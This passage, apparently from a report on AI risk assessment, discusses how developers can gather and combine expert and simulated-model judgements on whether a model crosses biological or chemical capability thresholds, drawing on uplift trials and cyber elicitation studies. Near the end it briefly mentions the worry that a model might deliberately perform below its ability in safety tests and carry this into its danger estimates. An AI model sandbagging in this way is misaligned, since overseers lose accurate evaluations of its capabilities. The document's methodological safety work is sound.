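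A bigger problem is that a bootstrap resamples the respondents but not the trial. All 77 respondents were predicting the same trial, and success in it was rare, so the group that gave the lowest numbers was the most accurate. If 30% of each group had finished the core tasks, the virologists would have been the most accurate. Parry and colleagues also ranked the respondents on 12 questions with known answers. The top 15 included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists, whereas chance alone would put about three virologists among them. This ranking adds evidence, but much less than 12 unrelated questions would, because it still measures accuracy about only one trial.

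The ranking also depends on which forecast one scores. Capability thresholds concern uplift, so the relevant forecast is arguably how much the models help. The superforecasters' medians imply that models would double the success rate, a rise of 8 percentage points, while the virologists' medians imply a rise of a third, or 10 points. Hong and colleagues later estimated a rise of about a third for the core tasks, though their 95% range for the ratio of success with models to success without them was 0.69 to 2.35. Dividing one median by another only roughly recovers what people believed about uplift, but the virologists seem to have been badly wrong about novices and no worse than the superforecasters about the models.

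### Why the virologists may have missed

Experts easily forget how hard their work is for a beginner. This fits the internet-only forecast, where AI played no part and the virologists' median was still more than four times the true figure. The trial's planners made a similar mistake. Although they had consulted experts and run pilots, novices found the protocols considerably harder than the planners had expected. But the planners overestimated the difficulty of cell culture, which they thought would be hard without a mentor and which more than half of each group managed. Specialists may misjudge difficulty in both directions because they seldom see what unsupervised beginners do.

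The superforecasters may also have had better forecasting habits. People with their training tend to start from how often similar undertakings succeed, and a series of unfamiliar tasks usually fails at some step. If a novice has a 40% chance at each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three is 0.4³, or 6.4%. An expert who considers each task separately and finds it fairly doable can overlook how unlikely the novice is to complete them all.

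Or the virologists may have pictured a trial more like work in their own laboratories, where a student who is stuck can ask somebody. There were only 17 of them, and Parry and colleagues had recruited them for their knowledge of virology, not for skill with probabilities. The survey can't show which of these explanations is right. It also doesn't show that experts always overrate AI. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, specialists expected some model capabilities years later than they arrived.

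Forecasting a trial is also a different task from judging a threshold. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models and had a researcher help run the trial, warns that the trial directly addressed only whether novices can use AI to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. The organisers supplied the materials and equipment, whereas CB-1 covers obtaining and using a weapon, and CB-2 concerns well-funded expert teams. A trial's results also depend on both the model's ability and the users' skill with it. Two in five participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped with troubleshooting. More determined users might have got more out of the same models.

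Of the 65 survey respondents who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents also judged that the risk would roughly double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

### Expert status and accuracy in other fields

Research outside biology gives similar reasons to distrust credentials. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than experts from other fields who followed the news, though both groups clearly beat undergraduates who had read only a short briefing. Experts who drew on many partial explanations did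 better than those who applied one big idea to everything.

This may not carry over well to virology. An economist can learn a good deal about a foreign election from newspapers, but a policy lead can't learn from them how to spot a fatal error in a protocol. The finding about thinking style probably transfers better than the finding about knowledge.

Mark Burgman and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, asked groups of scientific and technical experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on a set of questions, and then scored the answers. The experts largely agreed on who among them was best, but this ranking predicted actual performance poorly. A developer that consults the most eminent virologist it can find is therefore relying on a signal that was a poor guide in this study. Burgman and colleagues recommend broad groups, structured questions and feedback.

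### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Specialists also disagree about whether a novice with good written advice can do the laboratory work, and many exceedance probabilities depend on the answer. The work may require tacit knowledge, which is skill people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. If it does, and models can't convey that knowledge, a model can score very well on benchmarks and still be of little use to a novice.

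Brent and McKelvey (2025), in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reject this reassurance. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist with no scientific training who used online sources to teach himself to build a bomb, solving practical problems as they arose. They also questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a virus and judged the guidance accurate. Their argument depends on how they define tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the paper, explains that they consider knowledge no longer tacit once somebody can express it in words. They divide the supposed barrier into separate capabilities and argue that models can describe what each one requires.

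In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley considers definitions of this kind too narrow. She argues that some skill belongs to people who don't know they have it, some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up, and some lies in how an organisation works. Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. The factory in Kazakhstan received detailed protocols and samples but still took five years to start production, and its staff closed the gaps in their knowledge only after the designers came to work beside them. She also objects that most assessments stop at the making of an agent, although a weapon requires several further stages. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, likewise holds that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship.

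Neither side's main example settles much. Building a bomb is different from making a virus, and one man's success doesn't show how many others tried and failed. The Soviet factory had to manufacture a weapon on an industrial scale, which is harder than what CB-1 describes. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. If they are right, the team and organisational knowledge that Ouagrham-Gormley describes matters less.

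The Active Site trial is better evidence, and it partly supports both sides. Growing cells requires sterile technique and judging cells by eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor, yet 95 of the 153 novices managed it. But very few people completed the whole sequence. The obvious explanation was a lack of hands-on skill, because 56 of the 60 participants with access to models who requested materials for the DNA task had apparently chosen correctly, but only 12 of them succeeded.

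Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, rechecked this step with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND by going through participants' notebooks to see what they had used in their last attempt. Of the 60 participants, 27 had used the wrong materials and four more had used the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded. The success rate in the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The models had often given wrong advice about a choice that participants could have made entirely at a computer.

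This weakens the claim that tacit knowledge was the main barrier but doesn't refute it, because 17 of the 29 people who had chosen correctly still failed. The wrong advice also fits Ouagrham-Gormley's point that novices can't recognise a model's errors. But that inability is a safeguard only while models make such errors, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential ones. None of this evidence covers the stages after the laboratory. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer, for *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen bioattacks in history, which makes it hard to say whether a lack of knowledge holds attackers back.

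A developer's choice of specialists partly determines the answer. Although both would have excellent credentials, a panel that shares Brent and McKelvey's view will tend to give a capable model a high probability of crossing the threshold, and one that shares Ouagrham-Gormley's view will tend to give it a low probability.

### Seed questions and Cooke's method

Instead of inferring accuracy from credentials, organisers can measure it with seed questions, whose answers they know or will soon know but the assessors do not. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, set out the best-known way to use them in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991):

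1. Each assessor answers about ten seed questions about quantities. For each one they give a low, a middle and a high value, such that they see a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that the truth lies below it.
2. The organisers count how often the truth fell below the low value, between low and middle, between middle and high, and above the high value. For a well-calibrated assessor the shares should be close to 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
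3. They compute a calibration score C, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated assessor would miss these shares by at least as much through bad luck.
4. They compute an information score I, which is higher when the assessor's ranges are narrower.
5. They set the assessor's weight to C × I, or to zero if C falls below a cutoff.
6. They use the weights, scaled to add up to one, to average the assessors' answers to the question that matters.

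Suppose that one assessor's range from low to high contains the truth on nine of ten seed questions, and another's on five. A well-calibrated assessor would miss five or more out of ten only about 0.16% of the time, so the second assessor would get almost no weight, even with much narrower ranges. The scoring is designed so that assessors can't make up for overconfidence by being precise. Calibration scores can differ between assessors by a factor of a thousand, while information scores usually differ by a factor of two or three.

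The method has a reasonable record. Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke (2017) tested it on past studies by computing weights from some of the seed questions and scoring the weighted answer on the rest. It usually did better than a plain average. But Cooke is not a neutral judge of his own method, and an earlier check by Robert Clemen (2008) found no clear advantage.

An exceedance probability is the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, so the simplest adaptation is to ask yes-or-no seed questions and compare Brier scores. Luck strongly affects these scores. If an assessor gives 30% to ten independent claims that each really have a 30% chance of being true, the expected score is 0.21, but about three times in ten the actual score will be 0.13 or lower, or 0.29 or higher. Asking everybody the same questions removes some of this noise from the comparison, but far from all of it.

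A harder problem is that thresholds never resolve, so organisers can't use old threshold questions as seeds. They have to use proxies that call on similar knowledge:

- **Uplift trials before publication.** These come closest to what the thresholds describe. Active Site scheduled a follow-up to its trial for later in 2026.
- **Expert grading.** Assessors could predict in how many of twenty protocols written with a model independent graders will find a fatal error.
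- **Red teaming verdicts.** Assessors could read the first half of a specialist's report and predict the final rating.
- **Benchmark scores of a new model.** These are plentiful, but predicting them takes knowledge of AI progress more than knowledge of laboratories.

The best proxies are also the scarcest. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, and METR proposes running such trials about twice a year. Organisers can draw many questions from each trial, but the answers tend to be right or wrong together, so a dozen questions may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

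It is also uncertain how well skill at predicting proxies carries over to predicting thresholds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the 15 people who had best predicted the trial gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all respondents. The middle half of all answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, so people who predicted the trial accurately could evidently still disagree a lot about everything else. With so few seed questions, organisers should use them mainly to find badly overconfident people and give those people less weight. Small differences in score are mostly noise, and where there are almost no seed questions, the simpler ways of combining answers without performance weights are safer.

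### A panel for a CBRN threshold

A sensible panel for a biological question about CB-1 would have about twelve members. The evidence supports including each kind of member, but the numbers are a matter of judgement.

| Members | Number | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with recent laboratory experience | 4 | They can tell a bottleneck from a routine step and see errors that others miss. |
| People who have taught beginners or run uplift trials | 2 | The virologists' largest error concerned what novices can do. |
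| An analyst of past weapons programmes and attacks | 1 | Laboratory specialists may know little about the later stages. |
| An expert user of AI models | 1 | Trial participants may have got much less out of the models than was possible. |
| Superforecasters | 4 | They came closest in the survey and have practice in stating probabilities. |

The four laboratory specialists should include people from both sides of the dispute over tacit knowledge. If their probabilities differ widely, the developer learns that the dispute matters for this model, which it would not have learned from a panel drawn from only one side.

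Equal numbers of specialists and superforecasters are a reasonable starting point, and answers to seed questions can shift the balance later. Superforecasters should not replace the specialists, because they can't examine a protocol themselves and they beat the virologists on one trial by a margin that may be due to chance. But the survey doesn't justify leaving superforecasters out, since nothing in it suggests that specialists are better calibrated.

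The analyst adds knowledge that developers admit they lack. In a system card quoted by Transformer, Anthropic said it had "a limited understanding of the threat actors", partly because of restrictions on access to information. For CB-2, people who have led small research teams should replace those who have taught beginners, because the threshold concerns experts. For a chemical threshold, chemists should replace the virologists.

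The developer's staff should brief the panel and answer its questions but give their probabilities separately. They know the model best, but they work for a company that wants to release it. The developer should fix the panel's membership, or at least the rules for choosing members, before anyone sees the test results. Otherwise it could lower the exceedance probability by inviting different people.

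Many developers will struggle to find twelve suitable people who can see restricted results at short notice. A panel of four would keep most of the benefit if it consisted of two laboratory specialists who disagree about tacit knowledge, one person who has taught beginners and one superforecaster.

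## Collecting and combining the judgements

Structured methods let panel members exchange reasons while keeping their numbers private. If a developer instead emailed everyone for a probability and averaged the replies, some people would misread the question, others would overlook a test result that a colleague had noticed, and nobody would know why the answers differed. When a panel meets until everybody agrees, the first number mentioned tends to pull the others towards it, and people defer to the most senior person.

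The best-documented AI studies use the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Mark Burgman, who led the study of expert status, helped to develop it, and *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation Using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming et al., 2018) explains it. The AI studies concern cyber attacks, but the steps would be much the same for a CBRN threshold.

### IDEA step by step

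A facilitator starts by sending everyone the same briefing pack. For a CBRN threshold, the pack would contain the exact question, the text of the threshold, the model's test scores next to those of earlier models and human experts, the red teaming reports, and a sample of transcripts that includes failures. It should also list the tests the developer did not run. It should leave out the developer's draft verdict, because people who have just read "near the border, but below it" will probably give answers close to that. If someone asks what a word in the question means, the facilitator should send the reply to the whole panel.

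Many specialists have never had to state a probability, so SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, gives its experts practice questions and advice on forecasting (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*). To test whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers, Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve baseline probabilities, along with the written reasons for them, before giving all twelve to a cybersecurity expert to check. He objected to all three falsified estimates. The test involved only one reviewer, but a practice pack with a few planted errors would be an easy way to find out whether panel members read closely.

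Each person then answers alone and writes down their main reasons for the answer. Nobody sees anyone else's figure at this stage, so the first answers show how much people disagree before they influence each other.

Next, the facilitator shows all the answers without names and asks for the reasons behind the highest and the lowest. One person may have said 60% because the model rescued a failing protocol in a transcript that others had skimmed. Another may have said 5% because the tests cover only the early stages of the project. The group discusses these reasons to expose misreadings, share evidence and test arguments, but nobody has to agree at the end. SaferAI has superforecasters question the experts' reasons at this point.

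Each expert then gives a second answer, again in private, so that they can change their mind without embarrassment or keep their first answer without having to defend it. The organisers combine the second answers using a formula they chose in advance, and keep a record of both rounds.

### Quantities and yes-or-no questions

IDEA asks for a quantity in four parts. Take the wording suggested earlier for CB-2, which asks whether at least a quarter of well-funded teams would complete every stage of a project with the model. The share of teams that would succeed is a quantity, and a specialist might answer like this:

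| Part | Answer | Bias it counters |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest plausible share | 3% | Anchoring: the specialist has to think of reasons for a low value before settling on a number. |
| Highest plausible share | 30% | One-sided thinking: the specialist has to look for reasons on the other side too. |
| Best guess | 12% | Narrow ranges: people who start with a best guess tend to add only a little on each side. |
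| Confidence that the range holds the true share | 80% | Overconfidence: people asked for a 90% range usually give one that is too narrow, so they choose the range first and then say how sure they are. |

Experts attach different levels of confidence to their ranges, so the organisers rescale the ranges before comparing them. For example, an expert might give a best guess of 12% and an 80% range of 3% to 30%. To turn this into a rough 90% range, the organisers multiply each limit's distance from the best guess by 90/80, or 1.125. The lower limit becomes 12 − 9 × 1.125, or about 2%, and the upper limit becomes 12 + 18 × 1.125, or about 32%.

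The yes-or-no question needs a different form. Either a quarter of the teams would succeed or they would not, so the true answer is equivalent to 0 or 1. A range from 5% to 40% contains neither value, so it makes no sense to ask how confident an expert is that the range contains the answer. Hemming and colleagues therefore drop the fourth part, the confidence question, and ask for the lowest plausible probability, the highest and the best estimate. Only the best estimate goes into the combined figure. Setting the limits still makes experts consider arguments against their own view, and the facilitator can use the limits to ask useful follow-up questions, such as "What would you have to learn to say 40%?"

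Asking for both the share and the exceedance probability helps check whether an expert's answers are consistent. The specialist in the table leaves a 20% chance that the true share lies outside the range. If half of that chance is for shares above 30%, the probability that the share is at least 25% should be a little over 10%. If the specialist then answers 40% to the yes-or-no question, the two answers conflict, and the specialist should reconsider them.

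### Delphi and SHELF

IDEA is a modified form of the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. In classic Delphi, the experts answer in writing and never meet. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, the experts revise, and the rounds go on until the answers settle. Anonymity protects the experts from pressure by eminent colleagues, but the process is slow. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) puts a typical three-round study at three to four months. Answers may also settle because experts drift towards the group's average without learning anything.

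The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed, also starts with private judgements and a discussion, but the group must then agree on the probability distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to them. This works well when experts differ mainly because each knows something the others don't. It suits a CBRN panel less well, because specialists who disagree about tacit knowledge are unlikely to resolve that in one session, and an agreed distribution would hide their dispute from whoever decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

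### What happened when experts judged cyber capabilities

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a small IDEA study about the chance that a criminal group attacking a large US company would successfully develop and deploy malware. Professional forecasters had put that chance at 25% without AI. The experts estimated how much a language model would raise it, given the hardest task the model could solve in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. They did this for five tasks, which had taken the fastest human team between 7 minutes and five and a half hours.

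The researchers invited twenty experts and eleven accepted. Two then had to withdraw, two left halfway through the two-hour online workshop, and the researchers excluded two more who had misread the question. This left five complete sets of answers. For each task the experts had 7.5 minutes to read and answer, 5 minutes to discuss and 2.5 minutes to revise.

On average, the experts thought that the models of late 2024 raised the criminals' chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The width of the second range comes mostly from a split between two groups. To keep the discussions manageable, the researchers had divided the experts into groups A and B, which never talked to each other. The answers on the fourth task show what discussion did:

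| | First answers | Second answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |
| Gap between the group averages | 18 points | 25 points |

Discussion narrowed the differences within each group but widened the gap between the two groups. On the hardest task, group A ended at 70% to 75% and group B at 38%. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that the exercises were too tidy to be much of a guide to real malware work, and that few people know how to get the most out of a model. An organiser who saw only one group would have taken its agreement for solid knowledge.

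These numbers come from only five people, so they prove little, but the pattern matters for CBRN because the argument closely resembles the one about tacit knowledge. Murray and colleagues warn that groups of more than five tend not to make full use of everyone's opinion, so a panel of twelve would need three discussion groups. Each group should include people from both sides of the main dispute, and the facilitator should share each group's best arguments with the others before anyone gives a second answer.

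The pilot also shows how much the wording of the questions matters. During the workshop, the experts asked how good the victim's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. One expert's estimate for the easiest task fell from 75% to 30% after the discussion, probably more because of a misreading than new evidence. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate with every task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Organisers can reduce this pressure by varying the order.

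In December 2025, SaferAI published a much larger exercise, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models, each of which breaks a type of cyber attack into the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part, which was enough to cover only one of the models, on ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized firms.

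Even this one model required a lot of work from the experts. It had ten factors, and they judged each at five levels of AI capability, which makes 50 estimates per round. With four numbers for each estimate, a conscientious expert would write down 200 numbers and 50 explanations, then go through them all again in the second round. SaferAI estimates that one such model takes up to a month of part-time work.

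The experts disagreed far more about open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't go above 1. For the quantities, the spread also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently having ignored that baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of capability.

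Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they probably should if they notice that well-informed colleagues disagree. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some people with unusual views were just as confident as everyone else. This is a good reason not to give more weight to experts who say they are confident. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact results at this stage.

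### One broad question or many narrow ones

A developer can ask its panel directly for the probability that the model crosses the threshold, or it can break the question into steps and multiply the probabilities. For a biological threshold, it might ask how likely a team is to complete each of five stages with the model's help, assuming the team has completed the previous stage.

Specialists find narrow questions easier because they have fewer things to consider at once. A virologist can judge the laboratory stages and leave delivery to someone who has studied past attacks. The answers also show where experts disagree. If their estimates for the third stage range from 5% to 80% but are similar for the other four stages, the developer knows what to test next. Individual tests usually measure one narrow ability, so they are easier to connect to a single stage than to a whole threshold.

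Multiplying the estimates for each stage compounds small errors. If a panel puts each of five stages at 80%, the overall chance is 33%. If those estimates are all ten points off, the true overall chance is 17% (with each stage at 70%) or 59% (with each at 90%). A chain of stages also leaves out routes that nobody thought of, while a specialist who answers the broad question can make some allowance for them. Murray and colleagues also point out that experts may picture different methods when they answer each narrow question, so the combined result may not describe any project that could really happen.

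Agreement on narrow questions can be misleading. If experts agree on the probability of every stage but still disagree about the overall probability, they must disagree about how the stages fit together. Multiplying the agreed numbers then replaces that disagreement with the opinion of the organisers, who chose the structure.

The order of multiplying and averaging also affects the result. Suppose one expert gives two stages 90% each and another gives them 10% each. Multiplying first gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Averaging first gives 50% for each stage and 25% overall. The 25% figure mixes one expert's view of the first stage with the other's view of the second, although each expert thought the two stages were about equally hard. SaferAI avoids this by running the whole model separately with each expert's answers and combining the results at the end.

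For a threshold determination, the facilitator should ask the broad question first and last, with about five narrow ones in between. The broad answer is the one the developer needs. If an expert's narrow answers multiply to 8% and their broad answer is 30%, the facilitator can ask what the stages left out. The stages may have omitted an alternative route, in which case 30% is probably the better figure, or the expert may not have noticed how quickly probabilities shrink when multiplied. The facilitator should compare the product with the answer to the broad question about the share of teams that would succeed, because a project's chance of success is different from an exceedance probability.

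### Combining five answers

Suppose five assessors give exceedance probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 in the second round. Three common rules for pooling them give quite different results:

- **Mean.** The answers add up to 1.07, and dividing by five gives 0.21.
- **Median.** The middle answer is 0.10.
- **Geometric mean of odds.** Each probability p becomes odds of p/(1 − p), which gives 0.020, 0.053, 0.111, 0.429 and 1.5. The fifth root of their product is 0.150, and converting back gives 0.150/1.150, or 0.13.

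The same panel can therefore report 10%, 13% or 21%. The rules also react differently when one person takes a more extreme view:

| Rule | Original answers | 0.60 becomes 0.90 | 0.02 becomes 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Median | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The mean makes sense if the developer thinks that one of the five assessors is right but can't tell which. Each then has a one in five chance of being right, and the overall probability is the average of their answers. The mean's Brier score can also never be worse than the average of the assessors' individual scores. If the model is not over the threshold, the five assessors here would average 0.09 and the mean would score 0.05. If it is over, they would average 0.66 and the mean would score 0.62.

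The median is best when some answers may be mistakes. One expert's first answer of 75% in the Cybench pilot would have distorted a mean but barely moved a median. But the median also doesn't reflect how high the top answers are, even when the people who gave them are worried for good reasons. If the two highest answers had been 0.11 and 0.12 instead of 0.30 and 0.60, the median would still be 0.10, while the mean would fall to 0.08.

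The geometric mean of odds averages the answers on a scale where going from 1% to 2% is about as big a step as going from 30% to 46%. It is also consistent when new results arrive. Suppose a late test triples the odds of exceedance, and everyone accepts this. The pooled figure rises from 0.13 to 0.31, whether the five people update before pooling or the organisers update the pooled figure afterwards. With the arithmetic mean, updating first gives 0.36 and pooling first gives 0.45.

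Geometric means have also done well in practice. *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää et al., 2014) tested one on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events, and it beat several common rules. That version also pushes the result away from 50%, which is reasonable when people hold different evidence but much less so when they have all read the same material. The main danger of the geometric mean is that very low answers have a lot of influence, and a single answer of 0 makes the result 0 whatever the others are.

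For a threshold determination, the mean is probably the best main figure to report. Missing a dangerous model is usually worse than taking unnecessary precautions, and the mean still reflects the estimates of a worried minority. Weighting experts equally is the safe default when seed questions are scarce. The developer should choose the rule for combining judgements before any expert answers, because otherwise it could pick whichever rule gives the most convenient result.

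The developer also needs to keep the individual answers. In the panel above, one person thinks the model is more likely than not to be over the threshold, and another thinks it almost certainly isn't. Five people who all said 0.21 would produce the same mean, but they would agree that the model is probably below the threshold, with real doubt. When the answers differ as they do in the panel above, one person may know something important, so another hour of discussion or a test of the disputed point could change the result a great deal. The pooled figure may also not match anyone's opinion. On the hardest task in the Cybench pilot, the five answers average 58%, but nobody gave a figure between 38% and 70%.

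### Constraints on a CBRN panel

IDEA depends on people explaining their reasons, which can be dangerous in this field because an exact account of why the model's protocol would fail also shows how to fix it. Panels can usually manage with less detail, for example "the advice at stage three is wrong, and most beginners wouldn't notice". The facilitator can keep the full explanation in a file that only cleared members may open. If some members see more than others, the record should state who saw what, because differences between their answers may then come from the evidence rather than from judgement. Nuclear questions are the hardest, because classification may prevent a company from holding the discussion at all.

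There are also few experts to ask. SaferAI found only nine willing experts in cybersecurity, a field that overlaps with AI much more than biology does. Murray and colleagues believe that their method would work for CBRN risks, but they had tested it in depth only on cyber attacks, and they expect fewer people to know both AI and biology. A mixed panel partly solves this because no single member has to know both. Anonymity is harder to protect in a small field because specialists may recognise each other's arguments. Collecting answers privately still helps, but organisers shouldn't promise that nobody will guess who gave which estimate.

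Most panel members will also have some interest in the result. The developer pays them, controls their access to its models, and may hire them again. Some also work for biosecurity organisations that find it easier to raise money when the danger looks large. Excluding everyone with an interest would leave hardly anybody, so the realistic safeguards are to have members declare their interests, pay them a flat fee, and have an outsider run the process. The outsider should collect the answers and show them to the developer only after the second round, so that nobody can press a particular member to change their answer.

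Time is the last constraint. Neither the months of a classic Delphi study nor the weeks of a SaferAI risk model will fit between the final tests and a release. A developer can save most of that time by recruiting, clearing and training a standing panel in advance, and by settling the wording of the question before the model is ready. The rest could then fit into eight working days:

1. On days 1 to 3, members read the pack and give their first answers.
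2. On day 4, the facilitator prepares an anonymous summary and clears up questions about wording.
3. On day 5, the groups discuss their reasons and exchange their main arguments.
4. On days 6 and 7, members give their second answers.
5. On day 8, the organisers pool the answers and write up the disagreements.

This timetable works only with one broad question and a handful of narrow ones. If the developer tests several snapshots during training, the panel can give provisional answers about an early snapshot. Members may then stick too closely to those answers, so the final pack should list what has changed since then.

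### Language models as the panel

Since experts are scarce and slow, some researchers have tried replacing them with language models. In the *Scalable Delphi* study, five copies of a model each played a different specialist, such as a malware analyst or a threat intelligence analyst. Each copy gave an estimate and its reasons, another copy summarised the responses anonymously, and the five then revised their estimates. The study covered cyber risk and rising sea levels, but not CBRN risks.

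Nobody knows the answers to the questions such panels are meant to address, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested their simulated panel on questions they could check. They removed one AI system's score from a table of hacking test results and asked the panel to estimate it from the rest, using a single round of answers. For the two leading models they tried, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and real scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. The estimates were typically off by about 5 or 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other systems' scores.

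This result is impressive, but it is weaker evidence about thresholds than it seems, because most of the accuracy came from knowing the names of the AI systems. When the researchers hid the names of both the systems and the tests, the correlation became negative on two of the three tests. An unreleased model has no public reputation, so a simulated panel would have to rely on the briefing pack.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the Cybench pilot with a panel simulated by GPT-5.1. Its answers differed from group A's by 5.0 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. The simulated panel therefore imitated group A well, but nobody knows whether group A was right. SaferAI's simulated experts, which ran on a different model, tended to agree with the more conservative humans. Murray and colleagues found that, on the ransomware model, these simulated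 experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Once all the factors were combined, the human estimates of how much AI increased the total risk could be more than ten times the simulated ones.

Simulated panels also understate their uncertainty. In the tests with known answers, their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. Giving the copies different professions added little variety. In the first round of a repeat of the ransomware study, copies of one model in different roles differed by 2.4 percentage points, while different models in the same role differed by 4.8. After the copies had read each other's reasons, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models shrank only to 4.4. Five copies of one model are therefore much closer to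 one independent estimate than to five, and a developer that pooled them would get a misleadingly narrow spread.

A more basic objection to using models as judges is that a model may rate its own wrong advice about a laboratory step as correct, so a simulated panel could miss errors that a virologist would catch. In the Active Site trial, models often gave wrong advice about materials, and a panel of the same models might well have overestimated how much the models would help. If the developer uses its own model as the judge, that model may share the weaknesses of the system it is judging. Some researchers also worry that a model could perform below its true ability in safety tests, and this tendency might carry over to its estimates of danger.

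Defenders of simulated panels can reply that human experts make mistakes too, and that a method that takes hours can be checked and repeated in ways a human panel can't. Lorenz and Fritz give an example from the ransomware study, where the simulated experts' figures for ransom payments were too low. Their written reasons showed that most had multiplied the average payment by the share of victims who pay, although the question was meant to cover only those who paid. When the researchers reworded the question and ran it again, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median.

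A developer assessing a model's CBRN capabilities could use simulated panels in the same way, as a rehearsal. Putting the question to several different models a week before the human panel meets would expose ambiguous wording and gaps in the pack in time to fix them. The developer should leave the models' probabilities out of the pooled figure and not show them to the human panel before it gives its first answers.

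## Using specialists' views at second hand

In most threshold determinations, specialists test the model and report what they found, but don't state a probability that it crosses the threshold. An assessor, who usually can't repeat the tests, decides what the reports mean for the threshold. The assessor is making a second-hand judgement, which is a probability based on specialists' reports by someone who can't check their reasoning.

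Suppose a virologist writes that a model's protocol would fail at the third stage. A policy lead can't confirm this by reading the protocol, but can find out whether the virologist read all of it, whether another virologist agrees, and how often the first virologist's past judgments were correct.

### When it is reasonable to rely on a specialist

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that people can have good reason to believe a claim if they have good reason to think somebody else has the evidence for it, even if they don't have that evidence themselves and couldn't understand it. When a specialist's inquiry is better than any they could carry out, deferring to the specialist is more rational than working everything out alone. Specialists also depend on each other in this way. One of Hardwig's examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could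 have done the whole experiment.

Threshold determinations involve similar chains. A chemist who tests a model may rely on an AI expert to elicit its full capabilities. The developer's own scientists rely on the chemist's report, and the person who signs off relies on those scientists. If each of four people passes on the crucial point correctly 90% of the time, it reaches the end of the chain about 66% of the time.

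Assessors also need a way to decide what to do when specialists disagree, which Hardwig's argument doesn't provide. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, Alvin Goldman (2001) listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, what third parties think of the experts' competence, the experts' interests and biases, and their past record. For instance, a novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still check whether a predicted eclipse happens on time. Goldman warned that skilled debaters may seem more credible than they are, and that agreement from followers who would repeat a leader's view whether or not it was true adds no evidence for it.

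An assessor can turn these ideas into questions for each specialist:

| Question | Answer that should move the probability | Answer that should hardly move it |
|---|---|---|
| What did you see? | "I spent three days with the release version and read every transcript." | "I read a colleague's summary." |
| What would have changed your mind? | "I'd have said it was over the line if it had found the flaw in stage two unprompted." | "Nothing. Models can't do this." |
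| Who disagrees with you? | "A colleague does, because she thinks a team could work around that flaw." | "Nobody serious." |
| What is your record? | Scores on seed questions | A job title |
| What do you stand to gain? | A flat fee, whatever the verdict | A contract the developer may not renew |

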